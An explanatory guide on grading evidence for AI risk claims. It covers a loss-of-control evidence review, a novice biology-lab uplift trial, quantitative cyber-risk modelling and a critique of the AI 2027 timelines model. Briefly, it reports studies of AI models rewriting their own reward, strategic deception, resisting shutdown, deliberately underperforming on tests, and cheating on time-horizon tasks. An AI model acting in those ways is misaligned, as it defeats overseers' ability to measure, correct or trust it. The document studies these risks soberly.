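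If two explanations predict exactly the same observations, collecting more observations of the same kind cannot show which is right. For example, testing a model on ten thousand more questions from a public benchmark would not show whether it had memorised the benchmark, but testing it on new, unpublished questions might.

### Nineteen studies on loss of control

Uuk and colleagues applied the three validities to *loss of control*, which they define as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer an AI system's behaviour. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to assess this risk. From published accounts of how loss of control could happen, they identified eight properties that would contribute to it, then chose 19 empirical studies of those properties. Because some studies bear on two or three properties, the researchers made 25 assessments.

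Three of them independently rated each assessment "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each kind of validity, and the majority rating stood. Fixed rules turned the ratings into a verdict on each study:

- any "insufficient" makes the evidence *speculative*, whichever way it points;
- otherwise, mostly "caution" makes the property *weakly plausible*, or *weakly implausible* if the study found against it;
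- at least two "reasonable" ratings make it *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*.

A property is rated "highly" overall if at least one study has that rating and no study with a usable rating points the other way. It is rated "weakly" if that is the highest rating among the studies and most or all usable studies agree on the direction. It is rated speculative if the usable studies split about evenly or are all speculative. Uuk and colleagues then estimated what stricter and more lenient raters would have concluded.

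| Property | Assessments for / against | Verdict | Stricter scoring | Looser scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and pursuing goals independently | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a goal that fits the intended one only in training | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
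| Persuasion: changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how its performance is scored | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness: knowing what it is and what situation it is in | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
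| Strategic deception: creating false beliefs to get a result | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

"Plausible" here describes the strength and direction of the evidence and does not imply a probability. Converting "weakly plausible" into a likelihood of 2 out of 5 in a risk register would misuse the term.

Claims with the same label can rest on very different evidence. Seven assessments cover strategic deception, but most of the studies prompted the model towards deceiving or guided it strongly. For reward hacking, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. The models then rewrote their own reward in under 1% of trials, and retraining did not remove this behaviour. The evidence for agency comes mainly from coding and other technical work, and the persuasion results come from controlled settings.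 One study found much less self-preservation behaviour when researchers stopped telling the model that its values were under threat.

The claim about goal misgeneralisation rests on a single study, and Uuk and colleagues themselves doubt that the behaviour in it is goal misgeneralisation. Under their rubric, construct validity is "insufficient" when results could equally reflect something else, so a reviewer could reasonably reclassify the claim as speculative.

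How far did the raters agree? All three gave the same rating in 60% of cases, and two of three did in nearly all the rest. Uuk and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and runs up to 1 for perfect agreement. From their published ratings,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.729 - 0.642}{1 - 0.642} \approx 0.24,$$

where $P_o$ is how often a random pair of raters agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Chance agreement is high because 79% of all ratings were "caution". A different statistic that copes better with such lopsided ratings gives 0.67. The raters seldom clashed, then, but a scale on which almost everything gets the middle mark does little to tell a better study from a worse one. The raters' independence was also incomplete, since they had some shared access to AI-generated lists of each study's weaknesses.

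Situational awareness is the only property whose verdict changes direction. In the main scoring, three studies count against it, two count in its favour, and Needham and colleagues' study is speculative. The strongest study overall, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), counts against it. Stricter scoring can downgrade the two favourable studies to speculative, which leaves no favourable study to offset Phuong and colleagues' and makes the property *highly* implausible. Oddly, stricter standards then produce a more confident verdict.

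That outcome also requires the stricter rater not to mark down the study by Phuong and colleagues. It was rated "reasonable" on both construct and content validity by two votes to one, and changing any one of those four favourable votes to "caution" would have dropped it to "weakly implausible". A looser rater helps the favourable studies by accepting that memorisation is unlikely to explain what the models did. Even so, three studies would remain on each side, and the rule for conflicting evidence seems to give "speculative", not the "weakly plausible" in the table. The looser verdict on strategic deception has a similar problem, because the one study against the claim should rule out "highly plausible". Reviewers should check a table like this by recalculating a row or two from the published rules.

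Uuk and colleagues give no composite probability of loss of control because nobody knows whether the eight properties, which are supposed to be necessary contributors, would together be sufficient, and no validated model describes how they combine. They summarize their eight verdicts by calling loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. That rating is generous if the properties really are necessary, since they judged one of them weakly *implausible*.

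Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, which tend to report striking results, and argue that this makes their modest verdicts more credible. That argument is reasonable for the "weakly plausible" verdicts but weaker where the verdict depends on counting studies on each side. Their search ended in August 2025, so the verdicts describe models up to the middle of that year.

### Properties that nobody can safely test

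One objection to this kind of grading is that it penalises claims about the worst risks. No responsible researcher will let a model try to copy itself across the open internet to test whether anyone can stop it. If a high grade requires testing under realistic conditions, claims about the most dangerous properties can never get one, and a register that ranks claims by evidence will put them at the bottom.

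Uuk and colleagues largely accept this. They write that high external validity may be out of reach for the most dangerous properties because feasible evidence is limited, not because the capability is absent. They advise regulators to expect different amounts of evidence for different types of risk. They also treat weak evidence as a reason to look for more through outside assessments and incident reporting, but warn that nobody might be able to file a report after the worst incidents.

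The complaint is right in principle but explains less of their results than one might expect. None of the 25 assessments earned "reasonable" on external validity, yet their rule allows a "highly" verdict without it, and Phuong and colleagues' study got one. Seven assessments were "reasonable" on construct validity, but six of them missed the higher verdict because they covered too little of the property. Danger sometimes explains the narrow coverage, as with replication, but researchers can safely test reward hacking on a wider range of tasks, or deception with a wider range of prompts.

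Lowering the standard of evidence for dangers that are hard to test is also risky, because people could make the same excuse for almost any frightening claim. It is better to grade the claim on the evidence and add a note explaining why the grade is low: "untested", "tested badly" or "cannot be tested safely". Decision-makers can then choose to act on less evidence where waiting for more would be reckless. What to publish about a claim graded speculative is a separate decision.

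### The trial of novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues' trial is a good case for grading because its result is easy to misquote in either direction. They randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know who had used AI.

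The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as compatible with a large reduction in the success rate as with a doubling.

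The interval is so wide because hardly anybody succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of no difference.

The team then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence, which makes copying errors hard to spot. This estimate uses more of the data, and participants with language models did get further through nearly every task. But the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes 1, which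 would mean no benefit.

One explanation for why models that beat experts on written tests helped so little is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people pick up only by doing it. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task and found another explanation, which is that many participants weren't using the right materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right items. According to their notebooks, only 29 used both the right items and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29.

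Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the claim that manual skill was the main barrier. It doesn't establish that newer models would help novices finish, because the improvement is in answers to written questions, and 41% is the most favourable reading of the laboratory results.

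### The same claim under IPCC, GRADE and NUSAP

Other fields have been grading awkward evidence for decades. We can apply three of their schemes to the claim that *mid-2025 language models make novices more likely to complete the laboratory work involved in making a virus*.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, rates evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings together give a level of confidence, which the IPCC keeps separate from probability. The evidence here is limited because there is only one sizeable trial. If the reviewer also counts the written benchmarks, which point towards a large effect, agreement is low and so confidence is low.

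The IPCC scheme suits a large literature, and it shows disagreement that an average would hide. But it assigns higher confidence when studies agree, even if they agree because they share a flaw. For example, six of the seven assessments of strategic deception support the same conclusion, but most of those studies steered the model towards deception. A hurried reviewer might record "high agreement" without noticing the steering.

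GRADE, which medical guideline panels use, has four levels of certainty, from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then mark evidence down for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias, and can mark observational evidence up, for instance when an effect is very large. The laboratory trial starts at high and drops two levels to low, one for imprecision, given that interval, and one for indirectness, since participants did separate tasks with a harmless virus.

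GRADE requires reviewers to give a reason each time they lower a rating, and its "indirectness" category covers most of the problems with using AI tests to draw conclusions about real harm. GRADE works badly for claims that something is possible. A single well-documented case of a model deceiving its developers would prove that this can happen, but in medicine a single case is about the weakest evidence there is. GRADE is also of little use where nobody can run a trial.

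Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed NUSAP for policy questions on which the evidence is thin and contested, and set it out in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). The name stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The *pedigree* is a small table that scores where a number came from, usually from 0 to 4 in each column. Applied to the estimate from the trial, with columns from a later version of the table, it might look like this:

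| Part | Entry for the laboratory trial |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 1.42 |
| Unit | Success rate with language models divided by the rate without, on a typical task |
| Spread | 0.74 to 2.62 (95% interval) |
| Assessment | Probably a modest benefit; no benefit remains possible |
| Pedigree: proxy | 2: separate tasks and a harmless virus stand in for the real thing |
| Pedigree: empirical basis | 3: direct measurement, small sample |
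| Pedigree: method | 3: randomised and blinded, but the team chose this analysis afterwards |
| Pedigree: validation | 1: earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer |

The main weakness of NUSAP is that another reviewer might give different scores. Reviewers also should not average the columns, because a good method would then make up for a poor proxy. But NUSAP can handle a number from one expert's guess as easily as one from a trial, and readers can see at once which they have. It is the most useful of the three methods for the likelihoods in an AI register, which are mostly closer to guesses. GRADE is better for a claim that AI increases something when somebody has run a comparison, and the IPCC scales are better for summarising a whole literature.

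### What a register may say about the trial

The grades now have to show in the wording. Mukundan and colleagues would have an institution narrow a claim, find more evidence or withdraw it when the evidence does not support it as it stands. For the second and third claims in the register's original sentence, narrowing is enough:

In a randomised trial from June to August 2025, access to leading language models did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed three laboratory tasks that represent virus production. The share was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% with the internet alone. A later analysis of the same data estimated that novices with model access had a success rate 1.4 times as high on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and it did not test newer models, trained biologists or a dangerous virus.

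The register may add that, for novices using mid-2025 models in a well-equipped laboratory, a benefit on a typical task much above 2.6 times looks unlikely. Several shorter versions go too far:

- "AI does not help novices in the laboratory" treats a failure to detect a difference as proof that there is none.
- "AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed" leaves out the interval, and that someone chose the analysis after the fact.
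- "Five per cent of novices with AI can make a virus" ignores that the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and that participants never had to combine the tasks into one project.
- "Current models add little biological risk" applies a result from 2025 to models that nobody had built when the trial began.

Hong and colleagues write that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk from the most advanced models. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. More practised users might have got more help from the same models. But the team had also switched off safety filters that might have stopped an ordinary user. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect.

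The wording must include the date because four new leading models came out while METR's colleagues were still running the trial. An owner who keeps the entry should recheck it whenever a trial of newer models appears, and mark it as historical if none does. The trial gives no figure for the original claim that an attack is likely by 2030. Supporting that claim would take a forecast, or a model that includes a number for how many people would attempt an attack.

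## Testing the model that produced a number

A trial can measure one step on the way to a harm. A *risk model* sets out the whole chain or network of steps, assigns a number to each, and combines the numbers into a probability or an expected loss. Reviewers can rarely check that result against actual outcomes, but they can test the steps, the numbers and the arithmetic.

### From a scenario to an expected loss

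In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a six-step method they developed at the research organisation SaferAI, mainly by modelling cyberattacks.

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Their lists for hacking allow 560 combinations, which they cut down by dropping implausible ones and favouring those with a historical record.
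2. Break each scenario into parameters: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate every parameter for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much an AI system would help. These are mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts, through a structured procedure, what each parameter would be if a given benchmark task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve. Repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, so that a new system's score can be turned into an estimate of its effect.
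6. Combine the estimates by simulation. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. A computer draws one value for each parameter from these ranges, calculates the result, and repeats this many times.

For a single chain of steps, each run of the simulation calculates

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = N \times a \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k) \times L,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the attempts each makes in a year, $p_1$ to $p_k$ the chances of success at each step, and $L$ the loss from one successful attack.

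In an invented example, forty criminal groups each try ten times a year to extort money from a hospital by locking its files. To succeed, they have to get in, gain administrator rights, spread through the network, disable the backups and lock the files. Each of these five steps works half the time, and a successful attack costs the hospital $2 million. The chance that an attempt succeeds is $0.5^5$, or about 3.1%, so 400 attempts produce an average of 12.5 successes and an expected loss of $25 million a year.

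The simulation varies the parameters between runs, but it doesn't simulate whether an attack happens in a particular year. Suppose all the experts agree that each year has a 1% chance of one attack costing $1 billion. The expected loss is then $10 million in every run, and the $1 billion loss never appears in the results. Murray and colleagues write that their method supports claims such as "X % probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". Most readers would take that as the chance that damages in a given year exceed $Y, but the simulation shows the experts' uncertainty about expected annual damages. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understates risks with rare, enormous losses, and recommend modelling those separately.

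### Bayesian networks and bands

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. Jackson and colleagues contrast the SaferAI method with their own earlier proposal, which uses a Bayesian network to represent a whole system, including its defences, and to check whether the risk has crossed a threshold. Their proposal follows individual attacks in less detail than the SaferAI method does. The network shows explicitly which events depend on each other, and new evidence about one event changes the probabilities of the others. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as defenders adapting to attackers who then adapt to them.

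The two proposals differ less than their names suggest, since Murray and colleagues also combine their estimates in a Bayesian network. Their network leaves out many possible links to keep the calculation manageable.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that for new or very rare events, which have no failure records, assessors should choose among broad probability bands, each covering perhaps a factor of ten, instead of stating a precise probability. They calculate likelihood by multiplying the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that misuse leads to harm.

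Bands discourage false precision, but reviewers still need to check the calculation. If an assessor knows each of those three factors only to within a tenfold range, their product can span a thousandfold range. A regulator whose limit falls inside that range can't tell whether the risk is above or below it. A precise-looking figure from a simulation may be just as uncertain, so a reviewer should compare the ranges of the two methods rather than their central estimates.

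### Structure

For each step, the reviewer can ask whether the harm could happen without it. Criminals might extort the hospital without disabling its backups, for instance by threatening to publish patient records. If so, the backup step isn't necessary, and including it wrongly halves the estimate.

A reviewer can next check which routes the model leaves out and what rule it uses to combine those it includes. Suppose a criminal can get into the hospital's systems through a phishing email or a software flaw, and each works half the time. If he can try both and the attempts are independent, he gets in 75% of the time. If a failed attempt would alert the hospital and stop him trying the other, he gets in only 50% of the time. Murray and colleagues have a separate rule for each situation, and the choice between them can change the result more than a small error in the inputs would.

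Modellers can also add a "leak" term for routes that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. In the hospital example, a 5% chance of success by some unlisted route would raise the total from 3.1% to about 8%.

A missing scenario has the same effect on a larger scale, which is why many totals are only lower bounds. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that there is no objective test of when a list of scenarios is long enough. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours attacks that have happened before and could miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. They argue that such new attacks are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That argument is reasonable for one year but weaker for longer forecasts.

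A total from an incomplete list of scenarios is a lower bound on the risk only if the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high. If those scenarios make up a third of the real risk and the model overstates each of them fivefold, the total is two-thirds higher than the real risk.

### Inputs

The reviewer asks where each number came from and grades the evidence as for any other claim. The reviewer can also test the people who checked the numbers. Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. Others could repeat this test with little effort, but one expert catching three planted errors is little evidence that he would catch subtle ones, or that the other nine numbers were right.

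Some inputs that look like measurements depend heavily on a choice of method. An AI model's *time horizon*, as METR defines it, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR's June 2026 figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating is counted. In a forecast where the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, using the highest figure instead of the lowest brings every later milestone forward by more than 20 months. A forecast that uses one of these figures should also show the results with the other two.

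If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately underperforms, every parameter based on its benchmark scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if they added the probability of this to their models, it would outweigh every other parameter.

### Dependence between steps

The hospital model multiplies five steps at 50% each to get 3.1%. That is correct if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. If instead each attacker either succeeds at every step or fails at every step, each step can still have a 50% success rate, but half of all attempts succeed and the expected loss is $400 million a year instead of $25 million.

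Real cases usually fall somewhere between. Say half the attempts come from skilled groups that pass each step 90% of the time, and half from novices who pass each step 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of passing all five is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^5) \approx 29.5\%.$$

Most attackers who get past the first step are skilled, so their chance of passing the second is 82%, not 50%. A Bayesian network can represent this by making skill a common cause of success at all five steps.

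Multiplying the steps gives the right answer if each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. In the all-or-nothing case, every step after the first then has a probability of 100%, and the product is 50%, as it should be. The reviewer therefore needs to see the exact question the experts answered. They might answer 50% to "How often do attackers manage to spread through a network?" but should give a higher figure for "What share of attackers who already have administrator rights manage to spread through a network?"

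Murray and colleagues condition each step on the success of the earlier ones, which avoids the simplest form of the error as long as the experts kept the condition in mind. They left out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although an easier crime will probably attract more criminals. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independence. They consider this seldom justified for AI, because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Modelling every link takes a lot of work, since five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45.

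A practical compromise is to calculate the result twice, once with the steps independent and once with them succeeding or failing together. If both results lead to the same decision, nobody needs to estimate the dependence. Dependence of this kind raises the estimated risk when an attacker must complete every step, but lowers it when any one of several routes is enough. For example, a criminal with two ways into a hospital, each with a 50% chance of working, gets in 75% of the time if they are independent, but only 50% if the same defence stops both.

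### Splitting a claim into too many steps

A modeller can also get too low an answer by adding steps. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. The 12% is correct if there are twenty separate obstacles and attackers who have cleared the earlier ones clear the next 90% of the time. But often there are fewer obstacles than steps. Two steps may describe the same obstacle in different words, or a step may help the attacker without being essential. Experts may also say 90% about a step they think is practically sure to work, because 99% sounds rash, and each such answer lowers the result by another tenth.

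A detailed chain of steps describes only one way an attack might happen, while someone who judges the whole attack at once can allow for all the ways, including ones they couldn't list. The experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the separate steps, in which case the combined number doesn't correspond to any attack.

Murray and colleagues have sensible rules for avoiding this. They split a step until an expert can estimate each part, but leave out anything the attack doesn't need and any failure that an earlier step already covers. They keep a step whole when there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. Still, more detail shows which step is hardest for attackers and where a safeguard would help most.

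To check for over-splitting, the reviewer can ask a few experts who haven't seen the model to estimate the probability of a long stretch of the chain directly. If they say 40% and the model gives 12%, the model could still be right, but someone has to explain the difference before anyone uses either number.

### Sensitivity and stable rankings

*Sensitivity analysis* means varying a model's inputs and assumptions to see how much the result changes. In the hospital example, raising the probability of one step from 50% to 60% increases the expected loss by a fifth, to $30 million. Raising all five probabilities to 60%, as a better AI system might, increases it to $62 million. Testing inputs one at a time therefore understates the uncertainty when the inputs are likely to rise or fall together.

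When several inputs change at once, *Shapley values*, a method from game theory, divide the overall effect among them. You apply the changes in every possible order and average what each one contributes. Suppose AI doubles the number of attempts from 400 to 800 a year and triples their success rate from 3% to 9%, so that successful attacks rise from 12 a year to 72. If the extra attempts come first, they add 12 attacks and the higher success rate then adds 48. In the other order, the success rate adds 24 and the extra attempts add 36. The averages are 24 for attempts and 36 for the success rate, which add up to the total increase of 60.

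Jackson and colleagues suggest repeating this with estimates from different experts. If the success rate is the more important input each time, the ranking is stable, which they take as a sign that the model is at least internally coherent. A company could reasonably use a stable ranking to decide what to study next. But Jackson and colleagues also note that a stable ranking doesn't show that the total is right. The ranking may be stable only because everyone's estimates went through the same faulty formula.

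They add that an error in an input may matter less if large changes to that input barely affect the result. This is usually reassuring, but if the input ought to matter, it suggests a problem with the model, because the formula may be producing the answer regardless of the data.

### Rival models and experiments

The next test is to compare the model with one built on different assumptions. The second model can be very simple. For the hospital example, it could be last year's number of successful attacks multiplied by a rough growth rate. If the first model predicts 12 or 13 attacks and the hospital recorded 60, an input or the model's structure is wrong.

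Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that they are right if they share data, experts or software. Murray and colleagues asked a language model, in place of experts, to estimate AI's effects from two hacking benchmarks. The results differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. They were consistent, but the same language model produced both sets of estimates, so both could contain the same error. Disagreement between models helps to identify the assumption that matters most.

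Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can weight each weather model by its past accuracy, but AI risk models have no such record for catastrophes, so somebody would have to choose the weights by judgment. Testing a model against past years is difficult even for ordinary cyberattacks, because sources differ widely on how much damage the attacks did.

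*Partial validation* avoids some of this difficulty by testing one component of a model, or one change to it, instead of the whole. If a risk model assumes that AI doubles a novice hacker's success rate at some task, an uplift study can test that figure. The biology trial of mid-2025 models tested one possible component in this way. Success rates in both groups were well below what experts and superforecasters had predicted, so anyone who had used those predictions in a risk model would have had to lower them. The trial wouldn't have tested the model's figures for how many people try or how much harm a success does.

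Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before such studies report, so that they can't adjust them afterwards. They also expect some effects to be visible outside the laboratory. One of their models predicts that once AI systems reach near-perfect scores on a benchmark called BountyBench, criminal groups will each carry out many more attacks in which they lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. Security companies should be able to see such an increase, but they might not be able to tell what caused it, because attack methods and AI systems are changing at the same time.

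Even if every component passed its test, the whole model wouldn't be validated. Experiments could confirm that each of the five steps in the hospital attack works half the time, and the chance of completing all five could still be 3.1%, 29.5% or 50%. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same people through several steps in a row.

### The review of the AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is a scenario from 2025 in which AI becomes far more capable than humans during 2027. It came with a supporting simulation of when AI systems would become "superhuman coders", able to do AI researchers' coding much faster and more cheaply than people. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long review of the simulation, based on both its code and its description.

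One version of the simulation extended METR's time horizons into the future, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months. Titotal wrote out the equation, which the forecasters had not published:

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

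Here $H_0$ is the horizon at the start, $T_0$ the first doubling time, $\alpha$ the 10% reduction and $t$ the time since the start. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to $T_0/\alpha$, or 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon at that point, whatever the value of $H_0$.

The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of 256 hours, before allowing for AI speeding up AI research.

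| Starting horizon | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the result on the second of the forecast's two main curves by only 16 months. A reader who made this change in the forecasters' own code found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The small delay means that current AI ability, which the forecast was supposed to start from, hardly affects the second curve. This is a problem here, though such insensitivity would be reassuring in many models.

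The simulation also understated the uncertainty. The forecasters used a 10% reduction in every run, so the spread of dates didn't reflect any doubt about one of the most influential inputs. They also gave about 40% probability to an "exponential" curve, but the speed-up they added for AI-assisted research made that curve faster than exponential too. When titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards, it implied that AI progress was already more than 60% faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had put the effect at 3–30%.

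Titotal then compared rival curves fitted to METR's data, which had only eleven points. Two curves with three adjustable parameters each fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, none of which Titotal endorsed, could each be defended with a plausible story, and their forecasts for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

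The forecasters' preferred version began with the date when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve with an assumed ceiling of 2.0 and reported that ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. Their sensitivity analysis left out ceilings below 1.5, such as 1.4, at which AI would never reach the target score. The simulation code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, not dates from the fitted curve. Titotal at first called the description of this step false, then withdrew the charge because the description did list those dates, but still considered it misleading.

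The forecasters paid titotal a $500 reward for finding errors. They dropped one argument for the accelerating curve, agreed that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary, and apologised for publicising a graph that didn't closely represent the model's results. They defended the assumed ceiling, saying that known solutions already scored well above where an unconstrained fit would flatten out. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and thought it reasonable to adjust trends by judgment when the data leave out important factors. In a longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they argued that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone.

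That is a good reason to build the model but a weaker reason to rely on its dates. The review shows that the dates depended mostly on the forecasters' judgment about the shape of the curve and only slightly on METR's measurements. It doesn't show that the dates were wrong. Readers should therefore treat them as informed opinion rather than as the extension of a measured trend. The forecasters' record on other predictions can be scored separately.

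The case also shows that a quick check can miss many faults. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier look at the same code, in which its author distrusted the accelerating curve and gave it a probability of about zero, but didn't notice how strange it was or find many of the other faults. Titotal found these problems by writing out the equations, running them backwards and comparing the code with the description.

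Before the review came out, the forecasters had prepared a revision that treated the 10% reduction as uncertain and moved the median dates to 2029 and 2030. It also made an accelerating curve more likely, though often with a delayed start. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced it in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A major reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding is fully automated. Titotal had criticised the earlier formula for that speed-up, but the change alone doesn't show how much the review influenced it.

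## Running a structured expert review

The dates in the AI 2027 model depended mostly on the forecasters' judgment about the shape of a curve, and many other numbers in AI risk documents also come from judgment. When no data can replace that judgment, a reviewer can still find out whether other informed people would judge differently, and why. *Structured expert elicitation* is a fixed procedure for obtaining, discussing and combining experts' numerical judgments. An ordinary meeting takes less effort, but its conclusion often depends more on who spoke first, or who is most senior, than on what the group knows.

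### What to ask, and whom

The organiser has to decide whether the panel will judge the evidence, the number or the wording. For example, the bank's entry on deepfake fraud gives a 30% chance of losses of at least £5 million in 2027. Fraud investigators can judge whether the case files support the entry. Forecasters with good records can help assess the 30% estimate, even if they know little about voice cloning. The board members who will have to act on the entry are the best people to test its wording. If the organiser only asks "Do you agree with this entry?", a "no" could be an objection to any of the three.

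Before inviting anyone, the organiser should list the kinds of knowledge the question needs and the main positions people hold on it, then recruit people to cover each one. The choice of panellists can largely determine the panel's answer. In one forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction nearly eight times as high as superforecasters did, so a panel drawn from either group alone would have shown far less disagreement than exists among informed people.

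All the experts should get the same dated set of readings, including the best evidence against the register entry. They should write down their own estimates before they see the register's. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) describes how a first estimate, whether from a colleague or a preliminary analysis, constrains later judgments even when new information points elsewhere. For the same reason, experts should answer alone before they talk. Once they have heard one another, their answers may all reflect one person's thinking, and the others' independent views can't be recovered.

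### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It works like this:

1. The organiser sends every expert the same question and reading.
2. Each expert privately returns a probability with written reasons.
3. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the spread, the main arguments for higher and lower numbers, and the reasons behind any outlying answers.
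4. The experts revise their answers or keep them, and explain why.
5. The facilitator repeats the last two steps until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out.

Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to contradict a famous one, but the process is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites an estimate of three to four months for three rounds.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method named after its four steps. Experts *investigate* the question and answer it alone, then *discuss* their answers. Each expert then makes a second private *estimate*, and the organiser *aggregates* these estimates with a formula. The experts use the discussion to clear up ambiguous words and share evidence, and they don't have to agree.

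IDEA also splits each question into four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how sure the expert is that the true value lies within that range. Suppose an expert gives a range of 20% to 50%, with a best guess of 30%, and is 60% sure of the range. To compare this with other experts' 90% ranges, the organiser can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives a range of 15% to 60%. This adjustment is crude, but without it a range the expert is 60% sure of would be treated the same as one they are 90% sure of.

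Conversation resolves misunderstandings faster than written summaries do, but it gives persuasive speakers more influence. Delphi is a reasonable choice when participants differ a lot in rank, and IDEA when the question is new and people are likely to misread it.

### A panel on AI and malware

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to turn benchmark results into probabilities. The benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions and records how long the fastest human team took on each. The researchers picked five tasks relevant to malware. For each task, experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company if it used a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The researchers told the experts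 that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

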